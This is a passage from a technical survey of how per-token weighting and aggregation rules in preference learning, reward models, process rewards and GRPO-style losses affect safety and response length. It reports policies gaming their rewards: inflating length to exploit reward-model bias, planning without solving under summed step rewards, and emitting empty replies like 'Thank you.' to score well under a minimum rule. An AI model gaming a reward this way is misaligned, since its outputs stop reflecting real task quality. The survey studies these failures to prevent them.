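and its gradient is that of ordinary fine-tuning with each token's term multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t d_t)$. This factor is 1 at the start of training and falls as the token becomes more likely, faster when $\beta_t$ is large. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token's log-ratio reaches 1, its factor is 0.24 at positions two to five and 0.95 after position five.

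After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 23.4% of the harmful requests unsafely, up from 1.5%. With the constraint, it answered only 3.2% unsafely, and its summaries scored slightly lower on a measure of word overlap (50.1, compared with 51.7 without the constraint). The constraint reduced Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, but did not reduce Gemma's.

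This loss and temporal decay both give larger coefficients to early tokens. A large coefficient makes the policy learn more from a token under temporal decay, but in this loss it makes the learning stop sooner.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also protects safety during fine-tuning, but selects tokens by content. It ranks the vocabulary by how much each token's probability differs between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model on harmful questions, and constrains the top-ranked tokens wherever they occur.

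### More weight or merely more change

Shao and colleagues and Qi, Panda and colleagues found nearly the same curve, with high divergence at early positions, but interpreted it in opposite ways. Shao and colleagues took the early divergence to show where alignment takes effect, and concluded that training should concentrate there. Qi, Panda and colleagues considered it a shortcut and concluded that training should extend to later positions. The curve is not enough to settle the disagreement, because it shows where training with equal weights changed the policy, not where the differences in quality lie. It can also understate later changes. If training makes a model open with "No" instead of "Yes", the whole answer changes, yet the original and trained models may agree on every subsequent token when given the same opening.

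Experiments that change the token weights or the text provide better evidence. Qi, Qiu and colleagues generated the first tokens of each answer with a DPO model and the rest with its reference model. This gave more reward for the same total KL divergence than blending the two models at every token. Together with the truncation results, this finding supports giving early tokens more weight in general chat data, at least when answers are scored by reward models and benchmarks.

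The argument weakens when the quality of a response depends on its end. If two solutions to a problem share their first 299 tokens and differ only in the final answer, a decay of 0.98 per token multiplies the first informative log-ratio by 0.0024. The model would then learn almost nothing from a pair that would be useful under DPO without decay.

Later safety work also shows that shallow change is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained with DPO in stages. Average suppression of rejected-answer tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones.

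*ShallowDefend* (2026) comes closest to separating a token's position from its function. It trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, give its decision in a single token and then reply. The peak in divergence moved from the first tokens to around the decision token, with divergence also spread over the assessment and fading after the decision. In ordinary chat, the opening words of a response usually settle the decision, so position would be a fair proxy for importance there but a poor one in responses that reach their decision later.

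## Reward models: one score per response or many

Developers build a standard reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number. The model processes the prompt and the whole response, and the new layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into the score $r(x, y)$. Earlier tokens affect the score only through that state. The pairwise loss compares only these scores, so it has no token terms to sum, average or weight.

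The score can still depend on length. The state at the last token can encode how long the response is, and if annotators tend to choose longer responses, the reward model can lower its loss by using that information. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine a reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. A length term does not cancel between responses of different lengths, so adding 0.01 per token to every score changes the margin between a 300-token and a 100-token response by 2.

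### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained reward models on WebGPT (human judgments of long answers), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue preferences), then ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

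"A Long Way to Go" separated the effect of length on reward from that of content by sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. Gains within buckets made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift toward longer answers. The 2% figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers after PPO were as short as those before it. In runs with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%. The method also counts an improvement in content as an effect of length if the improvement requires a longer answer.

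Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest at a target length $L$. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. A preference for length among the simulated annotators does not fully explain this. Choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the formula did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Dropping the KL penalty lowered the formula's win rate on all three datasets, so the penalty probably kept the policy from reaching the target length with repetitive text.

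The table shows the results of attempts to stop the growth. Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO. A dash means that the reward did not rise in training or that the paper reports no result.

| Intervention | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL coefficient tripled to 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
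| Length penalty in the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long outputs left out of updates | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Rewards rescaled by running mean and deviation | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Preference data balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added to the data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only low-confidence pairs kept | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

The high KL coefficient nearly halved the length of the WebGPT answers but did not shorten the RLCD ones. The length penalty worked on only one dataset. The only clear success came from balancing the data on Stack, where answers became shorter than the starting model's and still beat those from ordinary PPO.

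Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by removing pairs until a preferred response was as likely to be, say, 20 tokens shorter than the rejected one as 20 tokens longer. Before balancing, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Balancing lowered it to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, which suggests that it had learned little besides length.

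A rule that always picks the longer response agrees with 56% to 63% of the labels, so the length imbalance in the data is much milder than the length correlations in the trained models. Singhal and colleagues examined the margins of individual training pairs to find out why. Most margins stayed near zero throughout training. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, including when it was wrong. A small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the label may therefore influence the model disproportionately.

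### Length in newer reward models

Newer reward models depend less on length, but the direction of the bias now varies with the task. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 and a verbose correct one of about 480. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when comparing the two short answers but usually preferred the verbose correct answer to the incorrect one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove length bias, sometimes ranked a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

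One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, nevertheless gave higher rewards to longer responses on the general benchmark RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Fein and colleagues reduced this average to 0.04 by removing the direction in the model's internal state that separates verbose from concise answers. When they used the corrected scores to pick the best of the 64 answers, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models.

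Even when a reward model's scores correlate only weakly with length, answers can grow longer once a policy optimizes those scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model. The policy's answers on Arena-Hard doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. They attribute the added length to the reward model's length bias, but the aggregation rule in the policy's loss could also have contributed, and they did not vary it.

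Their remedy multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length relative to the group's mean length $\bar\ell$:

$$\hat R(x, y) = \frac{R(x, y)}{1 + \alpha\, |y| / \bar\ell}.$$

Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. At $\alpha = 0.33$, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. With this factor, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the score reached 92.8. Subtracting a length penalty rewards brevity equally however bad the answer is, and in their comparison it shortened responses quickly but lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. Multiplication makes the gain from brevity proportional to the reward. It works only if rewards are never negative, because shrinking a negative reward would favor longer responses, so they first pass the score through a sigmoid.

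A penalty that successfully controls length can still worsen other aspects of a model's responses. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 0.08 from the reward per token, with four random seeds per setting. The strongest penalty cut responses from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. A plausible explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging, which adds tokens and which reward models already tend to score lower. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that measured enough other features of the trained policy's output to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

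They also show how a bias can seem to disappear when it has only changed sign. A published calibration method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across answers pooled from all AlpacaEval prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before calibration. The correlation within a prompt is the one that matters for training, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the best policy.

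### Combining the scores of steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution, so scoring the whole solution requires a rule for combining the step scores. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human labels of steps in mathematical solutions. At the end of each step, the model predicts the probability that the step is correct, and they multiply these probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct. Their outcome reward model, trained only on whether the final answer was right, needs no such rule because they use only its prediction at the last token.

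The table applies seven rules to a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and then to the same solution with one more step.

| Rule | Three steps | Plus a good step (0.9) | Plus a bad step (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Sum after subtracting 1 from each score | −0.7 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
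| Product | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Last | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

When all scores are positive, the sum rises with every added step, even one that is probably wrong. Subtracting 1 from each score preserves the order of the steps but makes every added step lower the sum, which favors stopping early. The product behaves like this second sum because its logarithm is a sum of negative numbers. A step that scores above the current mean raises the mean but not the minimum, which an added step can only lower or leave unchanged. The last score reflects earlier steps only to the extent that the model took them into account when scoring the final step.

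### Choosing among finished solutions

When step scores only serve to pick one solution from a fixed set, the choice between reasonable rules for combining them has little effect on accuracy. Lightman and colleagues selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. They note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares using the last score and the product to choose among eight solutions. Average accuracy was 40.7% and 40.6% respectively for one generating model, 24.7% and 23.7% for a second, and 42.1% with both rules for a third. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports poor results for the maximum, since one excellent step cannot make up for an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but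 the developers kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

The rule for combining step scores should match what the scores mean. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare scores based on two kinds of label. Human annotators and language-model judges label whether a step is correct. The cheaper Monte Carlo method estimates the chance of eventual success by generating several completions from each step and recording how often they reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the product or the minimum works best with correctness labels, and the last score with Monte Carlo labels. The last Monte Carlo estimate already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying it by earlier estimates counts the same risk repeatedly. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had found a similar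 pattern, with the last score performing poorly for a model trained on human step labels and better for models trained on outcomes or automatic labels.

Current practice for combining scores also depends on their form. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the outputs of models that return probabilities, but takes the minimum output of models that return arbitrary real numbers, since multiplying those would make no sense.

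Rules with similar accuracy can differ greatly in which solutions they select. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) deleted one step from a solution, scored the edited version again and returned it to a pool of 32. If the other scores stayed the same, deleting the first step of the example above would raise the product from 0.43 to 0.48 and lower the geometric mean from 0.76 to 0.69. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, the deletion changed the product's selection 9.6 percentage points more often than the geometric mean's, 10.1 points more often than the minimum's and 12.7 points more often than the last score's. On unedited pools scored by a Qwen model, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 216 of 500 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, although the product was right on 372 of the 500 and the geometric mean on 369.

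### Training on a sum or a minimum

During reinforcement learning the policy can change how many steps it writes, so the incentives in the table matter much more. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual sum of step rewards with a minimum. Under the sum, each step gets credit for its own reward plus all later ones. Under the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get nothing. In practice the paper uses a smooth version that weights each step's reward by a softmax of its negative, which gives the lowest rewards the most weight.

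One of their training examples has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, and its final answer is wrong. The table shows the credit computed with the exact minimum, before any baseline or KL penalty.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit under the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
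| Credit under the minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The sum makes the planning steps more likely and the calculation steps less likely, including the correct one at step 4. A policy trained on this signal learns to plan without solving the problem, and Cheng and colleagues observed this behavior. The minimum discourages all steps up to the worst error.

The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models and about 8,000 mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum, the best checkpoint reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on checked final answers alone. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. This gain comes entirely from AMC23, a small benchmark on which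 accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

The collapse is strong evidence against summing these rewards, most of which are positive for correct steps, but weaker evidence against summing in general. A run with the rewards shifted so that a correct step gets zero would show how much of the failure comes from summing and how much from giving a positive reward for each step.

Scoring a response by its lowest step reward can also fail. After 270 training steps on process rewards alone, the policy began to produce empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The process reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so a response with a single harmless step gets a high minimum score. Adding rewards based on checked answers prevented this.

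The baseline can also reintroduce a bias against solutions with more steps. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the group's average step reward at every step, solutions with more steps had more subtracted from their total reward, and the policy learned to write everything as one very long step. They switched to a per-token baseline and divided by the maximum generation length, which is constant, rather than by each response's length.

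### Token rewards learned from preference pairs

A reward model can also learn a score for every token from comparisons of whole responses. Call the reward of token $t$ $\rho_t$. The simplest approach puts the sums into the pairwise loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \rho_{w,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \rho_{l,t}\right).$$

DPO's implicit reward is the special case $\rho_t = \beta d_t$. Summing token rewards assumes that a response's quality is the total of its tokens' contributions, so a single fatal error lowers the score only through that token's own reward. As with DPO's log-ratios, the preference labels constrain only the totals, not how those totals are split among tokens.

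Adding a constant $c$ to every token's reward acts like the uniform shift in log-ratios described earlier. It changes a summed margin whenever the two responses differ in length, but cancels from an averaged one. Pairs of unequal length therefore determine $c$ when token rewards are summed, and a preference for length in the labels can become a per-token bonus. Training on averages leaves $c$ undetermined, which is harmless as long as the policy also trains on averages. But if a developer then sums the token rewards in reinforcement learning, an arbitrary $c$ becomes a bonus or penalty for length.

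Segment-level rewards have the same problem, since the constant is multiplied by the number of segments. A policy could raise its reward by changing where the segments break, for instance by adding blank lines if those mark the boundaries.

Another approach keeps the reward model's single score and divides it among the tokens. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cite a method that does this with attention weights. If the shares add up to 1, a longer response has smaller shares but the same total, so dividing the score adds no reward for length. Yang, Xiao and colleagues also cite Q-RM, which learns a value for each token and reportedly converges 12 times faster on grade-school mathematics. These values already include expected later reward, so summing them would count the same outcome many times, as multiplying Monte Carlo step scores does.

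### Weighting token rewards by inverse length

Yang and colleagues' own method, from October 2026, takes token rewards from any source and converts them into advantages. For a group of $K$ responses, it computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_k|} r_{k,t}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_k|} (r_{k,t} - \mu)^2, \qquad A_{k,t} = \frac{r_{k,t} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

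Suppose a 100-token response earns 1 on every token and a 300-token response earns 0. Weighting all tokens equally gives a mean of 0.25. The inverse-length weights give 0.5, so the two responses lie equally far from the baseline. Ordinary GRPO, which averages one reward per response, would also use 0.5. The weighting therefore preserves a property of GRPO when rewards differ by token. It does not correct a length bias in GRPO's baseline, although the paper suggests it does. The loss still averages over the tokens of each response, so any bias from sequence averaging remains.

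Unlike the sum and the minimum, this formula credits a token for what happens later only through a shared outcome term in its reward. For code, that term combines compiler results with ratings from language-model judges, and tokens on or near a faulty line receive an extra penalty. For mathematics, the term indicates whether the final answer is correct, and a language model's judgment of each step adjusts the reward of that step's tokens.

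The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to write web components in React, a JavaScript library. By step 40, more than 80% of the outputs compiled with BoT-GRPO. GRPO approached that level only near step 90, and two other GRPO variants, DAPO and GSPO, took 65 to 70 steps. A version of Cheng and colleagues' minimum reached about 84% and then fell toward 61%. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to unbounded aggregation of rewards, but a minimum always stays within the range of the step scores, so the cause is probably something else. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, BoT-GRPO solved 9.6% in one attempt and GRPO solved 6.6%. With two attempts, they solved 16.8% and 8.7%.

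The GRPO baseline in these comparisons received no line-level penalties or step verdicts, so BoT-GRPO had more information as well as a different formula. Most configurations ran with a single seed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the inverse-length weights. An experiment could isolate it by keeping the token rewards fixed and computing the group statistics once with those weights and once with all tokens weighted equally.

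## Averaging rules in policy-gradient training

The policy-gradient method GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length. In March 2025, two research groups argued against that division, and each proposed a different replacement. Writers still disagree about which of the three rules makes answers longer.

### The gradient of expected reward

For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is the expected reward,

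$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive its gradient step by step. Differentiating directly gives $\sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is not an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling cannot estimate it. The identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns it into one:

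$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} g_t\right], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The vector $g_t$ is the token's score function, the direction in which the parameters must move to raise that token's log-probability fastest.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled response. The subtracted term is $b\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and this is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. With the advantage $A(y) = R(y) - b$, the gradient is

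$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(y) \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} g_t\right].$$

Length appears only as the upper limit of the sum. When an agent uses tools, the transcript also contains text from the environment. The probability of that text does not depend on $\theta$, so its terms vanish and the sum covers only the tokens that the policy generated.

GRPO's baseline, the mean reward of a group, depends on the sampled response because it includes that response's reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that this is harmless. In a group of $G$ responses, subtracting the group mean from a reward gives $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the other rewards. The factor is the same for every response, so it acts like a slightly smaller learning rate.

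Dividing by length undoes the argument for baselines. The subtracted term becomes $b\, \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$, which is generally not zero. A sequence-averaged update therefore follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{R(y) - b}{|y|}\right],$$

with $b$ held fixed during the step. If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a correct response is worth $(1-b)/|y|$ and a wrong one $-b/|y|$. Among correct responses the shortest is worth most, and among wrong responses the longest costs least. Relative to expected reward, this is a length bias in both groups, in opposite directions.

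### GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO

All three methods sample $G$ responses to a prompt and give every token of response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$. They also share the form of the token loss, which comes from PPO:

$$\ell_{i,t} = -\min\big(u_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(u_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big).$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ is the token's importance ratio. GSPO instead uses one ratio for the whole response, which a later section examines. Clipping stops the policy from moving further on a token once its ratio has left the allowed range in the direction the advantage favors. On freshly sampled responses, every ratio is 1 and the gradient of $\ell_{i,t}$ is $-A_i\, g_{i,t}$. The aggregation rule then sets each token's weight.

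*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with sequence averaging and with advantages scaled by the group's standard deviation:

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The full loss also contains a KL term, which is covered in the section on KL penalties. *DeepSeekMath* writes the PPO objective with the same division by length. Its experiments capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so a token in a 200-token answer had at most about five times the weight of a token in a 1,024-token answer. Reasoning models produce much longer responses, and with a cap of 20,480 tokens the ratio can reach about 100.

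Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, keep the scaled advantages and average over tokens instead:

$$L_{\text{DAPO}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{|y_1| + \dots + |y_G|}.$$

DAPO also refers to the paper's whole recipe, which raises the upper clipping limit, discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and changes how overlong responses are rewarded.

Liu and colleagues call their version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant $C$ and leaves out the standard deviation:

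$$L_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \ell_{i,t}, \qquad A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R).$$

The reason for dropping the standard deviation is that dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the average size of the advantage in a group is $2p(1-p)$ without the division and $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. A group with one correct response in eight has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group without the division, and 66% with it. The division therefore narrows the gap, but evenly split groups still have more weight.

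Verma (2026) overstates this effect in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training on a few GPUs, by saying that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. In the example above, only the single correct response has an advantage of larger magnitude, at 2.65 compared with 1 in an evenly split group. The seven wrong responses have −0.38 each, compared with −1.

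### One group of four responses

Suppose a group contains correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens and wrong responses of 400 and 800 tokens. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones in GRPO and DAPO, and 0.5 and −0.5 in Dr. GRPO. The table shows the weight that multiplies the advantage at each token, with $C = 1{,}000$.

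| Response | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Constant denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.0025 | 0.000625 | 0.00025 |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.00083 | 0.000625 | 0.00025 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | 0.00063 | 0.000625 | 0.00025 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | 0.00031 | 0.000625 | 0.00025 |
| Share of all weight on wrong responses | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Sequence averaging reinforces each token of the short correct response three times as strongly as each token of the long correct one. It penalizes each token of the 800-token wrong response half as strongly as each token of the 400-token one. Under token averaging or the constant denominator, the gradient of every response's total log-probability is multiplied by the same number, with opposite signs for correct and wrong responses. Neither rule therefore creates a length preference among correct responses or among wrong ones.

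The effect on length is easiest to see at a point where one response stops and another continues. Suppose the two wrong responses are identical until the 400th token, where one ends and the other continues for another 400 without fixing the mistake. Sequence averaging lowers the log-probability of stopping with weight 0.00063 and that of continuing with weight 0.00031. If the two choices were equally likely before the update, continuing is now more likely. Now suppose the two correct responses differ in the same way at the 100th token. The update raises the log-probability of stopping with weight 0.0025 and that of continuing with weight 0.00083, so it favors stopping. Under the other two rules, stopping and continuing have equal weights in each case, so their odds do not change.

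A policy can learn this pattern only if the text so far contains some clue about whether the answer is right. Without one, the two pressures cancel when correct and wrong responses have the same distribution of lengths. At a success rate of $p$, correct responses occur with frequency $p$ and have an advantage proportional to $1-p$, while wrong ones occur with frequency $1-p$ and have an advantage proportional to $-p$. The average advantage is therefore zero at every length, regardless of the length weights. Dividing by length can thus make correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer without changing the overall average length.

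When length and correctness are related, the overall average length can change too. Compared with the sum, sequence averaging makes training more sensitive to the rewards of short responses and less sensitive to those of long ones. If the longest responses are mostly failures, training discourages them only weakly, the case that worried Liu and colleagues. Training can also strongly favor short responses when they tend to succeed. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes this happening in a model that detects many objects in an image and needs more tokens to report more objects. Early in training, its shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and sequence averaging pushed the policy toward reporting fewer objects. The developers switched to the constant denominator. This removes the extra weight on short outputs, but if those outputs earn more reward at that stage, even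 the exact gradient favors them.

In lecture slides, Lambert warns that sequence averaging can bias a model away from long responses and that token averaging can make it verbose, because long responses contribute more to the gradient. But the size of a contribution does not determine its direction. In the group of four, the 800-token response has half of the total weight under token averaging, and all of that weight pushes the model away from it. Token averaging encourages long responses when they are the ones that earn reward, as does the gradient of expected reward.

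### Evidence that wrong answers grow

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With both losses, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited further growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. The same difference in length appeared with a Llama-3.2-3B model that had extra pretraining on mathematics.

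These results fit the analysis of the weights, but Dr. GRPO both uses a constant denominator and stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation. The second change gives less relative weight to questions that the policy rarely solves. Responses to such questions tend to be long, so this change could explain some of the difference in length. A run with the constant denominator and advantages still scaled by the standard deviation would separate the two effects.

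The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, lengthened steadily during training with GRPO. Many readers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect, but Liu and colleagues argued that the loss could also be responsible. Their own appendix suggests that the loss was not the main cause. On 500 MATH questions, the average correct answer grew from 621 characters before reinforcement learning to 4,965 after it, and the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Correct answers thus grew eightfold, even though dividing the loss by response length favors short correct answers. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and 1.65 times afterward. The comparison leaves out truncated responses and pools questions of different difficulty, so it cannot rule out a smaller contribution from the loss.

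In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) gave the same explanation of the bias and looked for it on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B and tracked response lengths on the test set. With GRPO, correct responses became slightly longer, while wrong ones first shrank and then grew substantially. The same happened with a simpler method that raises the log-probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. When they trained on correct responses alone, both kinds stayed about the same length, but accuracy reached only 53.6%, against 71.4% for GRPO.

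This experiment shows that the growth depends on training against wrong responses. It can't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because no reported method trains on wrong responses without the division. The questions that remain unsolved late in training are also harder, which would lengthen the average wrong answer under any loss. Samineni and colleagues partly blame the practice of giving every token the same advantage, but the derivation above shows that this practice adds no length bias, since the exact gradient also gives every token the same advantage.

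PPO's objective does not divide by response length, but its implementations often did. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source codebases (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and report that all five normalized the PPO loss by response length, a practice that predates GRPO. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where developers pack text into fixed-length contexts, so taking the mean over tokens divides by a constant. Responses vary in length, so the same code divides by a different number for each one. The finding also complicates earlier reports from SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero that responses lengthen under PPO, because their code contained the length bias even though their formulas did not.

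### The case for token averaging in DAPO

Yu and colleagues criticized sequence averaging in long reasoning because it gives each token in a long response little weight. This slows learning from the reasoning in good long responses. It also failed to sufficiently penalize the gibberish and repetition that often appeared in the longest responses in their runs. They observed an unhealthy rise in both response length and entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are.

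In the group of four, token averaging doubles the weight on each token of the 800-token wrong response, which addresses the second complaint. The first complaint applies only to correct responses that are longer than average. The 300-token correct response is shorter than the group's mean of 400 tokens, so token averaging lowers its weight per token from 0.00083 to 0.000625.

Yu and colleagues added the techniques one after another to GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B to measure the effect of each. They averaged accuracy over 32 runs of AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition.

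| Training recipe | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + truncated responses left out of the loss | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + token averaging | 42 |
| + groups with uniform results discarded | 50 |

Token averaging brought the smallest gain, a single point. Repeating the test reduces the noise in each score but not the variation between training runs, which could account for a gain that small. Yu and colleagues value the change more for stability and healthier growth in response length. The order of the additions may also hide some of its benefit. When they added token averaging, the recipe already penalized responses longer than 16,384 tokens, with the penalty growing until the limit of 20,480. That penalty acts on the same long failures that token averaging is supposed to discourage.

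*Learning When to Think* (2026) adopts token averaging for a related reason. Its model chooses between reasoning modes that produce responses of very different lengths. Under sequence averaging, tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems, would have smaller gradients than tokens in the brief mode.

### Biased relative to what

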